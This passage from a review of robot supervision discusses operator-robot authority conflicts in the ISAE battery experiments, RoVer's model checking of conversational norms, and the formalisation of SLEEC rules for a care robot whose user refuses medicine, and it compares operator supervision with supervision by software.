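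*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot had different goals. At the French aerospace school ISAE, 14 people remotely drove a ground robot to identify targets. While each person was concentrating on a target, the experimenters simulated a failing battery, and the robot began returning to base. The battery icon turned orange, the control mode changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared.

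Ten of the 14 people didn't understand what was happening and kept trying to identify the target. The other four worked it out after 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds. Eye tracking showed that all four had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other two signs. Two people looked at both of the other signs, which showed what the robot was doing, but not at the battery icon, which showed why, and they never understood the conflict.

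In a second experiment, the researchers added software to resolve the conflict. The software replaced the operator's camera view for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Ten of 12 new participants immediately let the robot return. One took 26 seconds to do so, and another was still resisting after 50 seconds. Both said they had understood the message but thought the battery would last long enough.

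All 12 people noticed the conflict, compared with four of 14 in the first experiment. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, though the groups were in separate experiments, and both experiments used the same simulated emergency. Blanking the camera view also has an obvious drawback if it happens while the operator is steering around people.

The software represents control as rights that the person and the robot hold over resources such as the steering. An agent with access can use a resource when it is free. An agent with preemption can take a resource from the other agent, and an agent with a guarantee can't have a resource taken from it. If the person and the robot both have only access, each must wait for the other to finish. If both have preemption, they can take the steering from each other indefinitely.

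When a conflict occurs, the software first searches for a new plan that leaves these rights unchanged. If it finds none, it searches for one that changes them, and as a last resort it gives up a goal. For example, if the operator steers too close to an obstacle, the robot can temporarily gain the right to take over steering. A supervising authority could use the same scheme to specify who prevails in each kind of conflict. The EU's machinery regulation already does something similar by limiting the orders a remote human supervisor can give.

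### Checking a conversation before anyone has it

*Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2018) presents RoVer, a tool for designing conversations between people and robots. Designers build a conversation from small exchanges, such as greeting someone, asking a question or handing over an object. They can run several exchanges at once, so that the robot talks while it hands over a package. They also choose what happens next depending on whether the person is ready, busy or unavailable.

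RoVer converts the design into a model of states and transitions, and a model checker compares it with norms written in temporal logic. Two of the norms for a delivery robot are, in the notation used earlier,

□(human speaking → ¬robot speaking)

◇ farewell.

The first requirement forbids interrupting. The second requires the robot to say goodbye eventually, which it can't do if the person keeps it waiting forever, so the checker has to assume this doesn't happen.

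RoVer updates its report as the designer works. If the design contains only a greeting, RoVer warns in plain English that the interaction doesn't end with a farewell. If the robot repeats its greeting until someone answers, the design breaks a norm against pestering busy people, and the designer can fix this by making the robot wait silently. Adding a farewell can cause a new fault. In one version, the robot says goodbye while another part of the program is prompting the person to speak, so the robot might talk over their reply.

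Porfirio and colleagues tested RoVer with nine students, who designed a robot to answer questions at the entrance to a university building. Five then received the checker's report, and the other four looked for errors by hand.

| Measure | With the report | Without it | Statistically significant improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between perceived and actual errors, adjusted for complexity | 0.13 | 0.31 | Yes |
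| Ease of finding errors | 5.05 | 3.44 | Yes |
| Ease of understanding errors | 5.20 | 3.81 | Yes |
| Ease of fixing errors | 5.0 | 4.17 | No |
| Effort (lower is better) | 3.70 | 2.75 | No |

The report also didn't save time or lead to significantly better designs. The main result is fragile because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08 for the gap between perceived and actual errors, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the experiment may have underestimated how much RoVer helps with repairs, because the researchers switched off the feedback before the students began fixing their designs, so the students couldn't check whether their repairs had worked.

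The study tested designers and didn't measure whether people prefer talking to a robot that follows these norms. Their preference may depend on where the robot is used. Porfirio and colleagues cite a hospital where staff in one unit found a delivery robot's bids for attention disruptive, while staff in another found them friendly. A national regulator could hardly write one greeting rule to suit both units, but a designer could easily adjust the robot's behaviour for each.

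Later work by the same group focused on making robot programs easier to create and repair. *Bodystorming human-robot interactions* (Porfirio, Fisher and colleagues, 2019) explored prototyping by acting out a conversation. *Figaro* (Porfirio, Stegner and colleagues, 2021) combined a tabletop interface with program synthesis, in which software generates the program. But Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt point out in *Guidelines for a Human-Robot Interaction Specification Language* that researchers have few common standards for designing and validating such tools. An authority would therefore find it hard to compare one tool's results with another's.

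### When two norms conflict

If two rules about the robot's gaze conflict, RoVer prompts the designer to choose which has priority. The choice is harder when the conflict concerns someone's health. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a care robot whose user refuses to take medicine. Respecting the refusal protects the user's autonomy but may lead to harm.

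Stakeholders such as doctors, carers and patients decide beforehand which value should prevail, so the robot doesn't negotiate this with the user. Their conversation only reveals the refusal. Townsend and colleagues ask these stakeholders to imagine that they don't know their own place in society, so that each considers the possibility of being the patient. The team then writes the decision as a SLEEC rule with exceptions.

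The published rules show how easily the meaning can change during this last step.

| Medicine the user refuses | Rule in English | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait two hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Wait two hours, then give it and call support | Give it and call support within 2 hours |
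| Not critical | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
| Not critical, after ten refusals | Call support and reset the count | Call support and reset the count |

The English and formal versions differ in the three middle rows. For medium urgency, the formal rule makes the robot override a refusal within a minute, whereas the English version gives the user two hours. For low urgency, the formal rule sets a deadline but no minimum wait, so the robot could act at once. For non-critical medicine, the formal rule never forbids the robot from giving it. Because these formal rules don't contradict one another, a search for conflicts wouldn't reveal the problem, but a search for runs in which the robot gives someone a vitamin they have refused would.

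The medicine case is a worked example. Townsend and colleagues leave stakeholder interviews to future work and don't claim that the chosen outcomes are morally right. An authority would have to decide whether a robot may ever give medicine to an adult who has refused it.

Settling conflicts in advance lets an authority inspect the decision, but it can't account for everything a particular user might want. Dialogue with the user can help. When the ALMI robot asks a fallen user "Are you okay?", the reply supplies a fact that the assent rule needs, without changing the priorities the stakeholders set. A robot could also ask about preferences before an emergency, when the user has time to think.

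### People and software compared

| Design | Who sets the rule | Who detects a breach | How fast | What happens next | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based supervision by an outside authority | The authority, with engineers and stakeholders who formalise its text | Monitoring software, and later investigators | Often milliseconds for software, but months for some investigations | Software blocks or changes the action, and the authority can demand a correction or recall | Proofs, tests, monitoring trials and field records |
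| Operator supervision | The operator, through goals and judgement | The operator | 18.8 seconds on average for coffee customers to react | The operator redirects or stops the robot | Jiang and colleagues: 27 people in simulation; Stiber and colleagues: 49 people in a hallway |
| Shared or traded control | Designers set control rights, and both sides pursue goals | Either the person or the robot | 6 to 35 seconds for the four people who understood without a special message | The robot asks for help, or control changes hands | Mercier and colleagues: experiments with 14 and 12 people; Fong and colleagues: an observational study |
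| Norm-checked interaction | Researchers and designers, who formalise social norms | A model checker | Before use, while the designer works | The designer revises the program | Porfirio and colleagues: nine students |

The times are not directly comparable. Timing for a person starts when the problem becomes visible, but timing for monitoring software usually starts when data reaches it, and events that the sensors miss are never timed.

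People help most when something happens that the rule-writers didn't foresee. The coffee customers volunteered useful information about 58% of the errors. One suggested that the robot had not pressed hard enough to puncture a capsule, a detail that no general rule about serving coffee would include. Someone who knows the user can also recognise when a usual preference doesn't apply. For example, a patient who normally hates being woken may want to be woken when expecting a visitor.

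Software applies the same test every time, and an authority can inspect the test beforehand and the log afterwards. The ISAE operators, by contrast, all had the same three signs on their screens, but some understood within seconds and most never did. Software repeats its mistakes across a whole fleet, but engineers can correct every vehicle with one update, while a company has to retrain operators individually.

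Collaborative control uses human judgement without requiring someone to watch all the time, provided that the robot can detect when it needs help. Norm checking is useful earlier, because a planned conversation is easy to change before it takes place. It can't replace a monitor or an operator, because it can't observe what happens when a real person gives an unexpected reply.

### Testing combinations

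Of these studies, the second ISAE experiment comes closest to testing people and supervisory software working together. The software changed what the operator could see, and most operators then made the decision it was designed to encourage. The battery warning was correct in that scenario, and the experiment didn't include false ones, so it can't show whether operators would also have given up control when they should have kept it.

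Any design that combines an operator with software needs a rule for when they disagree. If the operator can always overrule the software, one wrong answer from the operator can defeat a sound rule, as it did in Austin. If the software's decision is always final, nobody can correct a false detection on the spot, and a car might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus with a broken stop arm. A designer could require a second person's approval before the car passes, but this would take more of the operators' limited time.

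Adding a person also helps less if the person and the software depend on the same sensor. Suppose a monitor misses four in every 100 violations and an operator misses 30. If their mistakes are independent, about 1.2 in 100 go unnoticed by both. But if three of the monitor's four misses happen because something blocks the camera, and the operator sees only that camera's images, the operator misses those three as well, plus 30% of the remaining one. Both then miss 3.3 in 100. Cheng and Zelinsky's shared camera view makes it easier to give the robot sensible instructions, but it makes this kind of shared failure more likely.

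Calinescu and colleagues propose that ALMI use the same rules in training and in operation. During training, the robot would learn from examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, such as calling for help with and without the user's assent. In operation, guardrails would enforce the rules, and the user's answers would supply some of the facts. A fair trial would include cases where the rule is wrong and cases where the person is wrong, and would count how often the final action was right in each.
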